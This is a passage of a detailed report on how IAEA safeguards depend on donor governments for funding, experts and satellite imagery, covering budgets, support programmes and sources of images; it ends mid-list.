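# How IAEA safeguards depend on donor governments for money, satellite imagery and expertise

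## IAEA safeguards and how they are paid for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna affiliated with the United Nations. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of inspections, measurements and analysis. All of the agency's roughly 180 member states pay for them through compulsory dues. Some also voluntarily give money, equipment, experts and satellite images, and the United States gives the most. Member states disagree about whether this help gives donors too much influence.

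The agency's staff, the Secretariat, works under a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. Every member state has a seat in the General Conference, and 35 of them sit on the Board of Governors, which supervises the Secretariat and judges whether a state has broken its commitments. The Secretariat's Department of Safeguards, which includes the inspectors, applied safeguards at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries in 2022, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

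### What a state agrees to

Article III.A.5 of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, authorises the agency to run safeguards. The obligation to accept them comes mostly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

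Under such an agreement, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, reports them to the IAEA, describes the design of its facilities and lets inspectors in. The inspectors check the accounts against the material present. They count and measure items, take samples for laboratory analysis, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials, while the five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily offered some of theirs for safeguards.

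This system missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors who regularly checked its declared material had reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working under a UN Security Council mandate uncovered the programme, including undeclared uranium enrichment plants. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors already knew.

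The agency had always been entitled in principle to ask about undeclared material, but in practice it had concentrated on what states chose to report. According to the IAEA (2013), between 1991 and 1993 the Board asked the Director General to verify that declarations were both correct and complete, meaning that what they contained was true and nothing was left out. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors have to look for something that nobody has pointed to. The Director General's report to the General Conference, *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1992), gave the main aim as better detection of undeclared activities and better access to them.

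The legal result was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that a state can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved its model text in 1997. A state with a protocol in force must report not only on nuclear material but also on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may also visit more places, at short notice. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force in June 2025, and 47 of those had no Additional Protocol.

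### How the Secretariat reaches a conclusion

Each year the Secretariat must draw a conclusion about every state under safeguards. It assigns each state to a state evaluation group, made up of Department of Safeguards staff with the expertise needed for that country. The outline below follows the revised procedure for these groups, which the IAEA finished in 2024.

The group first lists the ways the state could obtain material for a bomb, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. It then estimates how long each path would take, using standard times that the Secretariat worked out with experts from the European Commission and thirteen governments, including the United States and Russia. A path of two years or less counts as near-term, and one of five years or more as long-term. Shorter paths, and paths through sensitive material such as separated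 plutonium, get a higher detection goal and therefore more inspection. The group then chooses which measures to use, and how often, to meet the goals. Several layers of management review the plan before the head of the department approves it.

Standardisation is meant to ensure that states with similar nuclear industries and agreements get similar treatment. The IAEA claims that the method lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". By mid-2025 it had applied the revised procedure to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a clean record, but had yet to apply it to harder cases.

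During the year, the group collects the state's own reports, inspectors' findings, laboratory results, trade data, news, scientific papers and satellite images, and checks whether they are consistent. If the state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Secretariat usually concludes that its *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If an Additional Protocol is also in force and the group finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, the Secretariat can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency calls this the "broader conclusion".

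The Director General sends the results to the Board in a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. In its June 2026 statement on the report for 2025, the EU (2026) noted that 75 states had the broader conclusion and that the evaluation of 63 others with both agreements was ongoing. The Secretariat could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, because Iran had not let inspectors verify it.

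The Secretariat can be unable to draw a safeguards conclusion about a state without having found a breach. If it suspects one, the Director General reports it, and the Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and whether to take the matter to the Security Council. The Secretariat's role is meant to be technical, while the Board's is openly political because its members vote as governments.

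### Where satellite images come in

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, which makes them an obvious tool for answering the question Iraq had raised. In 1991, though, only governments had images sharp enough to be of much use. That changed in 1999, when a private American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to show details about a metre across.

The IAEA set up its Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001, and the unit had begun work by 2002. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a 2016 paper from the European Commission's research centre, describes the unit's purpose as an independent capability to exploit imagery. The agency's own analysts would interpret the images, where before it had depended on what governments told it, but the images still come from outside the agency.

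The unit's images help inspectors plan visits, for instance by showing which buildings have gone up since the last one. Analysts use them to check a state's declarations, since a photograph would show a large new hall that was missing from the site map. The images also help in the search for places the state has not mentioned, which the 2016 paper treats as perhaps their most important use.

When a state keeps inspectors out, satellite imagery can become almost the only direct source of information. After the attacks of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA had no access to the damaged facilities and turned to commercial satellite images. The agency reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday. Such images cannot show what the vehicles are carrying.

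The same limit applies in North Korea, which expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told the Board in 2019 that the agency could see signs of building work at one reactor and of continued use of a reported enrichment plant. World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities* reports that he said the agency could not confirm what the activities were for without access.

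### Two streams of money

Members' compulsory contributions fund the IAEA's regular budget. Each year the General Conference sets members' shares using a scale modelled on the United Nations' own. The shares depend mainly on national income, with reductions for debt and low income per head. A state that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote. For a long time, developing countries paid a reduced share of safeguards costs and richer members made up the difference, but the agency has been phasing out this relief.

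The other stream is extrabudgetary contributions, which governments and other donors give voluntarily, in cash or in kind. In-kind contributions are goods, services, staff time or training that the donor pays for itself. Mayhew and Kirsten, in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, trace the Board's authority to accept such gifts to one of the General Conference's first resolutions. For safeguards, the main channel since 1977 has been the Member State Support Programme, a standing arrangement through which a government gives this kind of help.

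*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, with €436.1 million for operations and €6.0 million for capital investment. It allocates €171.4 million of the operational part, or 39 per cent, to Nuclear Verification, the programme that includes safeguards. This is by far the largest share of the six programmes.

Next to these sums the document has a column headed "unfunded", for work that the agency plans to do but has no dues to pay for. It hopes that donors will. For Nuclear Verification in 2026 the two columns look like this, with operational and capital money added together:

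| Part of Nuclear Verification | Regular budget (€ million) | "Unfunded" (€ million) | Unfunded share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards implementation | 151.1 | 44.7 | 23% |
| Other verification activities | 3.2 | 5.0 | 61% |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Total | 172.4 | 51.3 | 23% |

The agency wants donors to cover a little under a quarter of what it thinks its verification work needs. This share comes from a plan rather than a record of gifts, so some of the money may never arrive. Much of what donors do for safeguards is also in kind. The agency looks to donors for a much larger share of its nuclear security work, which protects material from theft and sabotage. For that work, the same document lists €7.3 million in dues and €43.0 million unfunded.

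### What only dues may pay for

One reason for the difference is that the agency has a "statutory requirement to finance safeguards implementation through the regular budget", as Amano told the Board in the 2019 speech. The requirement comes from Article XIV of the Statute, which counts the cost of implementing safeguards among the expenses that the Board must divide among all members by the fixed scale. Inspectors are agency staff and inspections are the core of implementation, so members' dues pay for inspectors' salaries and visits.

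Without a fixed scale of contributions, a government that paid inspectors' wages could fund extra inspections of a rival, or stop paying after a finding it disliked. Even if it did neither, the inspected state could say that it might. Under the fixed scale, all member states share the cost of all inspections, including inspections of themselves, and no state's contribution is set aside for inspecting a particular country.

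The rule covers less than Amano's phrase suggests. The largest unfunded sum in the table, €44.7 million, is for safeguards implementation. Mayhew and Kirsten say the rule covers inspections, but note that voluntary money can fund research on safeguards technology and training. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), written for donors, makes a similar distinction. In it, the head of the safeguards department explains that dues pay for core work such as inspections, while improvements to the agency's capabilities depend increasingly on outside help. Donors therefore cannot pay inspectors' salaries, but they can pay for inspectors' instruments and the training to use them. The ability to use new kinds of satellite data is one of the 17 needs the document ranks highest.

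### Zero real growth

The pressure on the IAEA to seek outside money comes largely from a limit on growth in member states' dues. The budget grew after 1970 because the NPT brought in so many new states to inspect. In the 1980s the main Western contributors, who coordinated in the Geneva Group, began to insist on "zero real growth" across the UN system (Carlson and Tilemann 2026, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*). Under this policy a budget may rise only as fast as prices, so an agency with more facilities to inspect each year has to do the extra work with the same purchasing power.

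Even increases that only match inflation have been hard to get. When inflation jumped in 2022, Grossi asked for an 11.6 per cent increase for 2023 to keep up with prices, and the General Conference approved 6.6 per cent. For 2026 and 2027 the Secretariat again proposed zero real growth, with a rise of 3.8 per cent each year. Member states refused and settled on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros regardless of inflation.

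A 3.8 per cent rise on €442.1 million would have added about €17 million in 2026, and a second such rise would have put the 2027 budget some €34 million above the frozen one. These two amounts add up to the €51.0 million that the IAEA gives as the agency-wide reduction over the two years. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, noted that the draft budget update for 2027 kept to the freeze. The agency has limited room to absorb the reduction, since staff costs take 74 per cent of the operational budget.

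Late payment of dues can also leave the agency short of money. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. According to a statement by the EU (2026), more than half of the member states, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China above all, and call the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's programmes. A large contributor's politics can therefore affect even compulsory funding, though the threat of losing a vote has so far kept such states from defaulting for long.

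Carlson and Tilemann also say that some governments held the regular budget down as a matter of policy, whatever the work cost, and then made voluntary contributions to the programmes they considered vital. The agency's own plans are consistent with this. The unfunded part of its budget, across all programmes, rose from €87.6 million in 2018 to €187.6 million for 2026, while the operational regular budget grew by only a fifth. The Group of 77 put voluntary contributions at 34.7 per cent of the agency's revenue in 2025 and warned that relying on them too heavily could harm its independence. That figure includes development aid as well as safeguards.

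## How Member State Support Programmes work

The United States set up the first support programme in 1977, when the IAEA was struggling with the work the NPT had brought. The agency had mainly inspected research facilities and reactors before, and now had to check the entire nuclear industries of many countries. According to *Evolution of a safeguards support program*, a paper from the State Department and Brookhaven National Laboratory, it had no suitable technology for this and no research programme to develop any.

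The agency could have started its own research programme, but its members did not want it to. According to GAO, they saw the IAEA as a body that applies safeguards, and the agency accepted that governments should do the research. Another Brookhaven paper, *The U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards* (2008), gives the more practical reason that the agency's limited budget and scope left no room for research or for buying custom-made equipment. The two explanations are hard to separate because the member states decide both the budget and the scope. New safeguards equipment would therefore come mostly from countries that had nuclear laboratories and were willing to pay.

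The United States planned for the programme to last five years and cost $5 million. Other governments soon followed, including Britain and Japan in 1981. Congress asked GAO to look into the subject in 1982, and GAO found that eight other countries and one multinational organisation had formal programmes.

The programmes also went well beyond research. *IAEA Safeguards and Technical Support Programs*, a 1991 paper by Kessler of the State Department and Reisnan of Brookhaven, described the American programme from the inside. By then donors were supplying "much, if not most" of the training that inspectors received during their careers, and were also installing office computer networks. Kessler and Reisnan accepted that members' dues could pay for this kind of support, but expected donors to keep providing it as long as most governments insisted on zero real growth in the IAEA's budget.

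Donors train the IAEA's inspectors partly because of money and partly because inspectors need access to nuclear facilities. Inspectors learn to check an enrichment plant by walking around one, and the IAEA does not own any. The original argument, that the IAEA should not do research, does not explain this training.

### How the IAEA decides what to ask for

The Department of Safeguards sets out its needs in a series of documents, each more specific than the one before. Its internal Strategic Plan sets broad objectives. The *Resource Mobilization Priorities* lists the abilities the department lacks and wants outside help to acquire. The *Development and Implementation Support Programme*, which comes out every two years, breaks these down into work plans. Individual requests to donors follow from the plans. Kessler and Reisnan described a similar sequence in 1991, so the system is at least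 35 years old.

The current *Resource Mobilization Priorities*, document STR-410, is the January 2026 text for donors mentioned earlier. Before 2022 it was the department's "R&D Plan". The new name suits it better, since some of what it asks for, such as replacement laboratory instruments, is not research. To draw up the list, the IAEA consulted every division of the department. Section heads and directors then ranked the needs by five criteria:

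- how much the ability would help to detect violations and strengthen findings
- how much time or money it would save
- whether the benefit would justify the cost
- how serious the problem is, and the risk of leaving it unsolved
- how soon the department needs it

The head of the department and the directors approved the list. Each entry describes an outcome and leaves the method open. One top priority, for example, is to track moving casks of nuclear material without an inspector present. The list can change between editions, as it did when the IAEA (2024) replaced the top priorities for 2024–2025.

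Donors have no vote in this process, but they can contribute ideas. The department holds workshops on emerging technologies to inform the list, and Britain has paid for an expert to speak at one about 3D printing. The 2025 workshop was about artificial intelligence, which now has its own initiative in the department's strategy.

The two-yearly programme is more concrete. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) contains 26 plans, each with a named manager and all in need of extrabudgetary support. It covers development work however it is funded, so that donors can see where their help would add something. It includes day-to-day safeguards tasks only if they would otherwise have no funding. The IAEA planned to release the 2026–2027 edition early in 2026, alongside the new priorities, according to its programme for that year's Safeguards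 Symposium.

Most of the 26 plans concern a technique or a service, such as seals, surveillance cameras, sample analysis or training. Four concern a particular place or country: a Japanese plant for making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel (MOX), the wrecked reactors at Fukushima, Chornobyl, and verification of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A donor could therefore support the Iran plan and ignore the others, despite the ban on paying inspectors' salaries.

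Donors supply or pay for some of the people who work on these documents. For the 2020–2021 edition, Britain supplied a technical editor who checked all 25 plans for soundness, clarity and completeness. Since April 2023 Japan has paid for a "Support Programme Administrator" at the IAEA, according to a June 2026 task list from the Nuclear Material Control Center, a Japanese safeguards organisation. The agency therefore needs donors' help even to organise its requests for help, though judging by their titles, neither of these people seems to have the power to set priorities.

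### One task from start to finish

GAO's account of the Unattended Cylinder Verification Station shows how a task can develop. Uranium travels to and from enrichment plants in large steel cylinders, and inspectors have to confirm what is inside them. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system that would do this without an inspector present.

Two American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Los Alamos, worked out the measurement methods, using their own discretionary research money and funds from a US government office. There was no formal request at this stage, but the donor had already made an important choice because it decides what its laboratories study. If the laboratories had ignored cylinders, the IAEA would have had no methods to build on.

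The IAEA liked the results and in 2013 formally asked the US programme for a prototype. Such requests start when a member of the department's staff writes a task proposal on a form called an SP-1. Once the department approves the proposal, its Support Programme Coordination Team sends it to one or more support programmes. The duties of the team's head include reviewing new proposals, according to the IAEA's vacancy notice *Team Leader (SG-Support Programmes)(P4)* (2026).

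The IAEA formally initiates requests for support, but GAO found that it bases them on what it knows of each donor's interests, priorities and resources, and that it may name the programme it would prefer, or even a particular American laboratory. Tailoring requests in this way is sensible because it avoids asking for things donors will not give. It also means that donors' preferences have an effect before anyone refuses a request, so counting refusals would understate how much donors influence the agency's work.

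The donor then makes its clearest choice, which is whether to accept or decline the task. The IAEA's web page for prospective donors, *Member States Support Programmes*, lists "No annual commitments" as a benefit. A project can still go ahead after a refusal, because the agency can ask another donor and several programmes can share a task. If nobody accepts, the work has to compete for funding from members' dues or wait.

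Once a task is accepted, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the donor names its own contact. The task officer calls a first meeting and completes the work plan in consultation with the donor's contact. At this point the donor also decides how much to spend and, if the work takes place in its own country, who will do it. Britain has agreed to an "umbrella" task on specialised training, which lets the agency request a course or a visit to a nuclear site at short notice without starting the procedure again. Britain has also agreed to a broad task on new instruments, but its officials still decide on each piece of work separately.

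During a task, the IAEA and the donor write status reports and meet to review progress. The coordinators of all the programmes also meet in Vienna every two years. If a task needs more time or money, the donor can decline to extend it.

At the end of a task, the task officer writes a completion report on the results, the lessons and how the department is using what it received. The task closes when everyone involved agrees it is complete. Pacific Northwest delivered the prototype cylinder station in February 2022, nearly nine years after the formal request and about fifteen after the IAEA first proposed the idea.

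### How governments run their programmes

**The United States** separates decisions from management. The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, a committee of officials in Washington, makes the decisions. The Department of Energy chairs it, and the State Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, have one voting member each. In 1988 the State Department chaired the subgroup and the Defense Department had no seat, according to *Technology Transfer Significance of the International Safeguards Project Office*.

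The International Safeguards Project Office at Brookhaven, a national laboratory in New York State, manages the US support programme. Its duties include judging whether proposals are technically feasible, finding contractors, recruiting experts and tracking budgets (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *About the International Safeguards Project Office*). The office also has a liaison post at the US Mission in Vienna. It can approve requests of up to $25,000 without going to the committee.

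The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support's *U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017) requires every task to be consistent with the goals and objectives of the US government. When a request arrives, the subgroup first checks whether a federal agency is already doing similar work and, if so, asks that agency to take on the task. If not, it finds out whether an agency could adapt an existing project or begin a new one. It considers paying from the programme's main fund, the Program of Technical Assistance to IAEA Safeguards (POTAS), only after these steps. The subgroup also decides the scope, funding and contractor. The State Department sends the subgroup's decisions to the IAEA in a monthly cable.

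The money should go to American goods and services as far as practicable, with a "strong presumption" in favour of American experts. The programme is therefore partly a way of supporting US laboratories and manufacturers. It also steers the IAEA towards equipment that it may later need American firms to maintain.

The test of consistency with US goals is broad enough for the committee to refuse a request on purely political grounds. The committee can decide what tools the IAEA gets, but the procedure gives it no say over how inspectors use them or over the agency's findings.

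**The United Kingdom** has a simpler arrangement. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero pays for the programme, and the National Nuclear Laboratory, now called UKNNL, has managed it since 2008, according to UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026). UKNNL writes in its 2021–2024 report, *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, that it weighs each proposal against British capabilities and priorities before the programme accepts or declines it. "Priorities" could cover as much as the American test does, though the word is milder.

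The laboratory manages the programme and is also one of its suppliers. Its Preston site analyses samples of nuclear material that IAEA inspectors have collected. AWE Aldermaston, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, analyses the dust that inspectors wipe from surfaces inside nuclear plants. Both belong to a network of laboratories in member states that the IAEA has accredited. Because the network has many members, the agency can compare results from different laboratories, which limits how far any one government could distort a finding.

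The National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, which covers 2016–2021, shows how wide the support has become. British specialists ran a course on the signs of secret nuclear activity, usually twice a year. Former diplomats taught senior inspectors how to negotiate with uncooperative officials. When the pandemic stopped British teachers from travelling in 2020, British nationals already working at the IAEA took over one of the courses.

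Britain also paid for two Regional Information Collection Centres, which sent the agency summaries of scientific papers in their original languages, profiles of countries and regular political updates. This material feeds into the state evaluations that lead to safeguards conclusions, and the National Nuclear Laboratory says the agency would have less confidence in those conclusions without it. Training can shape how inspectors work, but these centres supply some of the evidence, and someone has to decide which papers and events to pass on. The centres therefore give more scope for influence than the supply of another radiation detector would.

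**Japan** calls its programme JASPAS, the Japan Support Programme for Agency Safeguards. The country's Nuclear Regulation Authority treats the programme as part of its cooperation with the IAEA. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *International Cooperation* lists the centre as the secretariat. *Some thoughts on interface between international safeguards and facility operation* reports that much of the early work went to the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, a state body.

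Unlike the United States and Britain, Japan has its whole nuclear industry under inspection, including a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that can separate plutonium from spent fuel. The June 2026 task list from the Nuclear Material Control Center includes training for inspectors at that plant. Japan has also paid for a MOX fuel specialist at the IAEA since July 2023, while the agency has been preparing to safeguard Japan's new MOX plant. Since November 2024 it has paid for a technical specialist labelled "JSGO Liaison", after the Japan Safeguards Office within the country's regulator.

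This is reasonable because few countries have such plants, and the people who know them best usually come from the countries that operate them. But a donor can then be under inspection in the same field in which it provides expertise, so the case for clear rules on whom these experts answer to is strongest here.

Other programmes are smaller, and several specialise. Germany trains inspectors for enrichment plants. It also runs a course on unannounced inspections jointly with the Netherlands and Britain, at centrifuge plants that Urenco operates in the three countries. Canada and Germany helped show that commercial satellite images could be useful for safeguards. Australia provides two laboratories that analyse environmental samples.

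The European Commission has a programme separate from those of individual EU members, and in 2022 it had more active tasks than any donor except the United States. The Commission also carries out inspections, since it runs the EU's regional safeguards system under the Euratom treaty. The United States had 105 active tasks in 2022, Russia had 12 and China had three. Russia was still on the IAEA list of programmes in January 2026, nearly four years into its full-scale war on Ukraine.

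After 2013 no government started a programme until Switzerland did in November 2021. The United Arab Emirates followed in March 2023 and Norway in September 2023, which brought the total to 24. Twelve belong to individual European countries other than Russia. The Emirates has the only programme in the Middle East, and South Africa the only one in Africa. So the governments that can offer or refuse help are a small and rather unrepresentative part of the IAEA's membership.

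### Cost-free experts and junior professional officers

Some donors send people as well as equipment. A cost-free expert is a specialist whose skills the IAEA lacks or cannot afford, and whose post a donor pays for in full or in part. The term "cost-free" refers only to the agency's regular budget. A junior professional officer is a young graduate who works under a senior staff member, usually for two years, with a donor paying the full cost. In 2022 cash from donors paid for 35 experts and 24 junior officers in the safeguards department.

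The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of expert by how they receive their salary:

| Type | Who pays the expert |
|---|---|
| A | The IAEA, from money that a donor has given it |
| B | The donor government, or an organisation in its country, directly |
| C | The IAEA and the donor, under a shared arrangement |

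The United States typically uses type A, which makes the expert somewhat more independent of Washington because the agency pays the salary. A type B expert's salary comes from home, so the expert has a more obvious reason to please the home government.

In all three cases the experts are IAEA employees with the same rights and responsibilities as regular staff. They may take part in inspections but cannot serve as inspectors, manage or supervise other staff, or sign on the agency's behalf. These limits keep them away from formal decisions but not from the evidence and analysis behind them.

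A British-funded fuel-cycle expert joined the IAEA in 2015. The expert's assessments of nuclear sites and activities became part of the state evaluations and so, according to the National Nuclear Laboratory, contributed to the department's annual conclusions. This is a form of influence, but it is also the work the agency asked for, and the evaluation group weighs such assessments against its other information.

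The IAEA describes each expert's job in a task proposal, and the donor decides whether to fund it and looks for candidates. For American posts, the Brookhaven office asks the national laboratories and private companies for nominations, advertises the vacancy and tries to find at least three people. Only US citizens can apply unless Washington makes an exception. An expert must be under 65 and a junior officer between 18 and 32. UKNNL records that the IAEA's safeguards department chose each of Britain's recent experts. The agency can therefore turn down a candidate, but it may have to choose from a shortlist of one nationality, even if someone from another country is better qualified.

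Once in Vienna, experts answer to the IAEA, and the agency's task officer writes a work plan for each of them. For American experts, a copy of the plan should go to the office at Brookhaven, and the safeguards department sends that office a report every quarter. The stated purpose of the reports is to track the progress of tasks, which a donor can reasonably expect, but they also mean that an international body regularly reports to one of its members on an employee's work. The 2017 rules do not specify what the reports must leave out, so protecting confidential safeguards information depends on the IAEA's own rules and on the expert's obligations as a member of its staff.

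Donors also benefit. The IAEA tells governments that sending experts will develop their national skills, and UKNNL describes its placements as "keeping British expertise at the heart of international nuclear governance". Experts return home knowing how the agency works, which is useful to a government whether it wants to strengthen safeguards or challenge them. Some of the jobs are non-technical, such as that of a British-funded communications officer who has helped since March 2023 to prepare public information and background material for the department's speeches.

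Under the American rules, the Subgroup prefers to send experts for new projects or one-off needs, and holds the IAEA responsible for staffing its essential, routine and long-term work. Appointments therefore begin at two years and normally end after five for experts, or two for junior officers. Yet the same rules list helping the agency "cope with budget constraints" among the reasons for sending people. Kessler and Reisnan had already found in 1991 that experts who came to build a new system for regular staff to take over often ended up running it themselves.

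## Where the IAEA's satellite images, software and analysts come from

When the IAEA's Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit began work in 2001, Britain supplied one of its first analysts, according to UKNNL. Donors have since paid for others. The unit's routine supply of images is commercial, and the IAEA states in its support programme for 2022–2023 that it "routinely purchases" images from companies under contract. Donors also give the agency images or money to buy them, and governments sometimes show it pictures from their own intelligence satellites. The agency has far more control over some of these images than others.

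| How the image arrives | Who chooses the place and date | Who holds the original file | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA buys it under contract | The IAEA | The company, which supplies a copy | The IAEA |
| The IAEA buys it with a donor's cash | The IAEA | The company, which supplies a copy | The donor |
| A government or company gives it free | Usually the giver | The giver, or the company that took it | The giver |
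| A government shows it from an intelligence satellite | The government | The government, which may not leave a copy | The government |

### Buying from companies

Most imaging satellites take pictures to order, which the industry calls tasking. The customer names a place and a period, and the company points a satellite there on a suitable pass. The customer can also buy an older picture from the company's archive. The IAEA's purchase contracts set the legal terms on which it gets images. The IAEA told its 2025 General Conference that by the middle of that year its analysts could pick pictures directly from a provider's online catalogue. They were also streaming images online and using images from radar satellites and from satellites that pass over the same place often.

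An archive covers only the places and dates that somebody has already photographed. When the agency orders a new image, it can choose the date, at least roughly. Either way, the company learns which places interest the agency.

Orders for satellite images can also fail. *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, describes a trial in May 2018 by Sandia, an American national laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky, funded by the US Department of Energy. For two weeks the team ordered images of an industrial plant under construction. BlackSky had only one prototype satellite in orbit, so it passed the orders to seven other companies. Of 33 orders, 26 produced an image, which arrived on average a little under two days after it was taken. At the end of the trial the team got six images of the plant within 25 hours, which was very unusual at the time. The IAEA was not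 involved, and there are many more satellites now, but the trial shows how little control a customer has after placing an order.

In the imagery unit's early years, until the mid-2000s, a few large companies such as GeoEye and DigitalGlobe dominated the satellite imagery market, and their satellites photographed a given site about once a week.

The IAEA's plan mentions "selected suppliers" without naming them or giving their number. *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs* (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by five of the agency's staff, contains images from companies including Maxar in the United States, Airbus in Europe, SIIS in South Korea, e-GEOS in Italy and ICEYE in Finland. It also describes how the agency uses daily images from Planet, another American company. A picture credit does not prove a contract, but the list suggests that the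 agency was not tied to one company or country. It had less choice for the sharpest images. In the paper's side-by-side comparison of resolution, the three sharpest images are all Maxar's, and one of those is a simulation of a satellite that had not yet flown.

The agency needs several suppliers because each type of satellite can collect only some of the information it needs. Images that show details smaller than half a metre let an analyst tell a cask from a cylinder and measure the height of a building. Planet's images are coarser, but its fleet of more than 180 satellites can photograph the same place several times a day. Radar works at night and through cloud. An analyst can compare two radar passes to see whether containers have moved in a storage yard, or whether the ground above a tunnel has sunk by a few centimetres. Thermal sensors detect the heat of a working factory, though in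 2021 the commercial ones were sharp enough only for large sites.

### Images that donors buy or give

Britain has helped the agency buy images and equipment since 2003. In each year from April 2021 to March 2024, it gave the safeguards department a cash contribution either for satellite images and equipment or for British projects that collect published information. The department buys the images and equipment itself, so Britain need not know which sites its money is spent on. UKNNL does not give a separate figure for images, only a total for the whole programme of more than £5 million, in cash and in kind, for over 35 tasks.

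The IAEA asks donors for money for new image subscriptions and, under "Reference Materials", for any access to images or subscription services they can provide. A donor that provides access could remain the account holder with the supplier. Account holders can often see what users have looked at, so a government might learn more about the agency's interests by giving access than by giving cash. How much more would depend on the terms of the account.

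The best-documented gift of finished images followed the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011. According to *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016), the safeguards department began collecting images that afternoon to look for damage at Japanese nuclear sites. By the end of May it had acquired 157 commercial images, 130 of them donated through a scheme called the Crisis Event Service. The first images showed damage at several sites, and the agency soon concentrated on the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. Its emergency centre used the images to keep governments and the public informed.

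Donors supplied 83 per cent of the images in that case, but this is weak evidence about ordinary safeguards work. Almost everyone wants the agency to see a disaster, and Japan had no reason to treat the pictures as an accusation. A company or government might be less willing to share pictures of a suspected enrichment plant, because the state in the pictures would want to know why it had shared them. Japan's documented role in the agency's imagery work is as the country photographed. None of the IAEA posts described earlier that Japan has recently funded is for an imagery analyst.

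The US government gives everyone free images from its Landsat satellites, and the European Union does the same with Sentinel-2, a pair of satellites that together return to each place every five days. Both programs photograph land on a regular schedule, so nobody has to request images of a suspect site, and the IAEA reveals little about which sites interest it by using the images. They are too coarse for counting containers, but Lafitte and colleagues use them to show things like fires, damp ground and water in ponds.

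### Pictures from intelligence satellites

The IAEA's Statute encourages members to share information they think would help the agency, which can include intelligence. A government that shows the agency a picture from one of its own satellites chooses the place, the date and how much detail to reveal. It may show the picture at a briefing without leaving a copy, because governments do not like others to know how good their satellites are. The agency pays nothing, but it cannot examine the original data or have the satellite take another picture.

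A satellite image supplied by a government can be genuine and still mislead, because the government has chosen it from many that the agency will never see. Analysts can sometimes check it by buying a commercial image of the same place. This works well for a building but badly for a convoy of lorries, which may have moved before the commercial image is taken.

The first goal in the IAEA's imagery plan is to get a wider range of commercial images and ensure that they are authentic, so that they can serve as "an independent source of information for the Agency". But the agency still needs companies to sell it the images, and governments can restrict what companies sell.

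### How many images, and who pays for them

The IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023, according to its yearly summary of safeguards figures. That is about five a day, or an average of nine for each of the 190 states with safeguards agreements, though the agency surely doesn't spread them evenly. It needs repeated images of places its inspectors cannot enter, such as Yongbyon in North Korea, where it uses them to keep a plan up to date for when inspectors return. The total may include donated images as well as purchased ones, and it is unclear whether it includes images that analysts only stream.

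The summary lists €162 million for safeguards from the regular budget, which members' dues fund, and €28 million in extrabudgetary contributions from donors, so the donors' share is about 15 per cent. It gives no such split for satellite images, and the donors' share of those may be different because donors choose what they support.

A rough calculation suggests that images are not a large expense. Haddal and colleagues reported in 2018 that BlackSky was offering pictures showing details a metre across for $400 or less each. At that price, 1,768 images would cost about $700,000, which is less than half of one per cent of the regular safeguards budget. The agency also needs sharper pictures, new orders and subscriptions, all of which cost more, but even at ten times the price, the images would take up only about 4 per cent of the budget. If donors stopped paying for images, the agency could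 probably keep buying them out of dues by spending less on something else, as long as companies were still willing to sell.

### What the agency asks donors for

The plan for satellite imagery in the 2022–2023 programme runs to seven pages, and much of it is a list of requests. The IAEA explained that the number of images on the market and the demand for analysis were both growing quickly, and that the questions its analysts had to deal with were becoming more complicated. Besides new subscriptions, it wanted:

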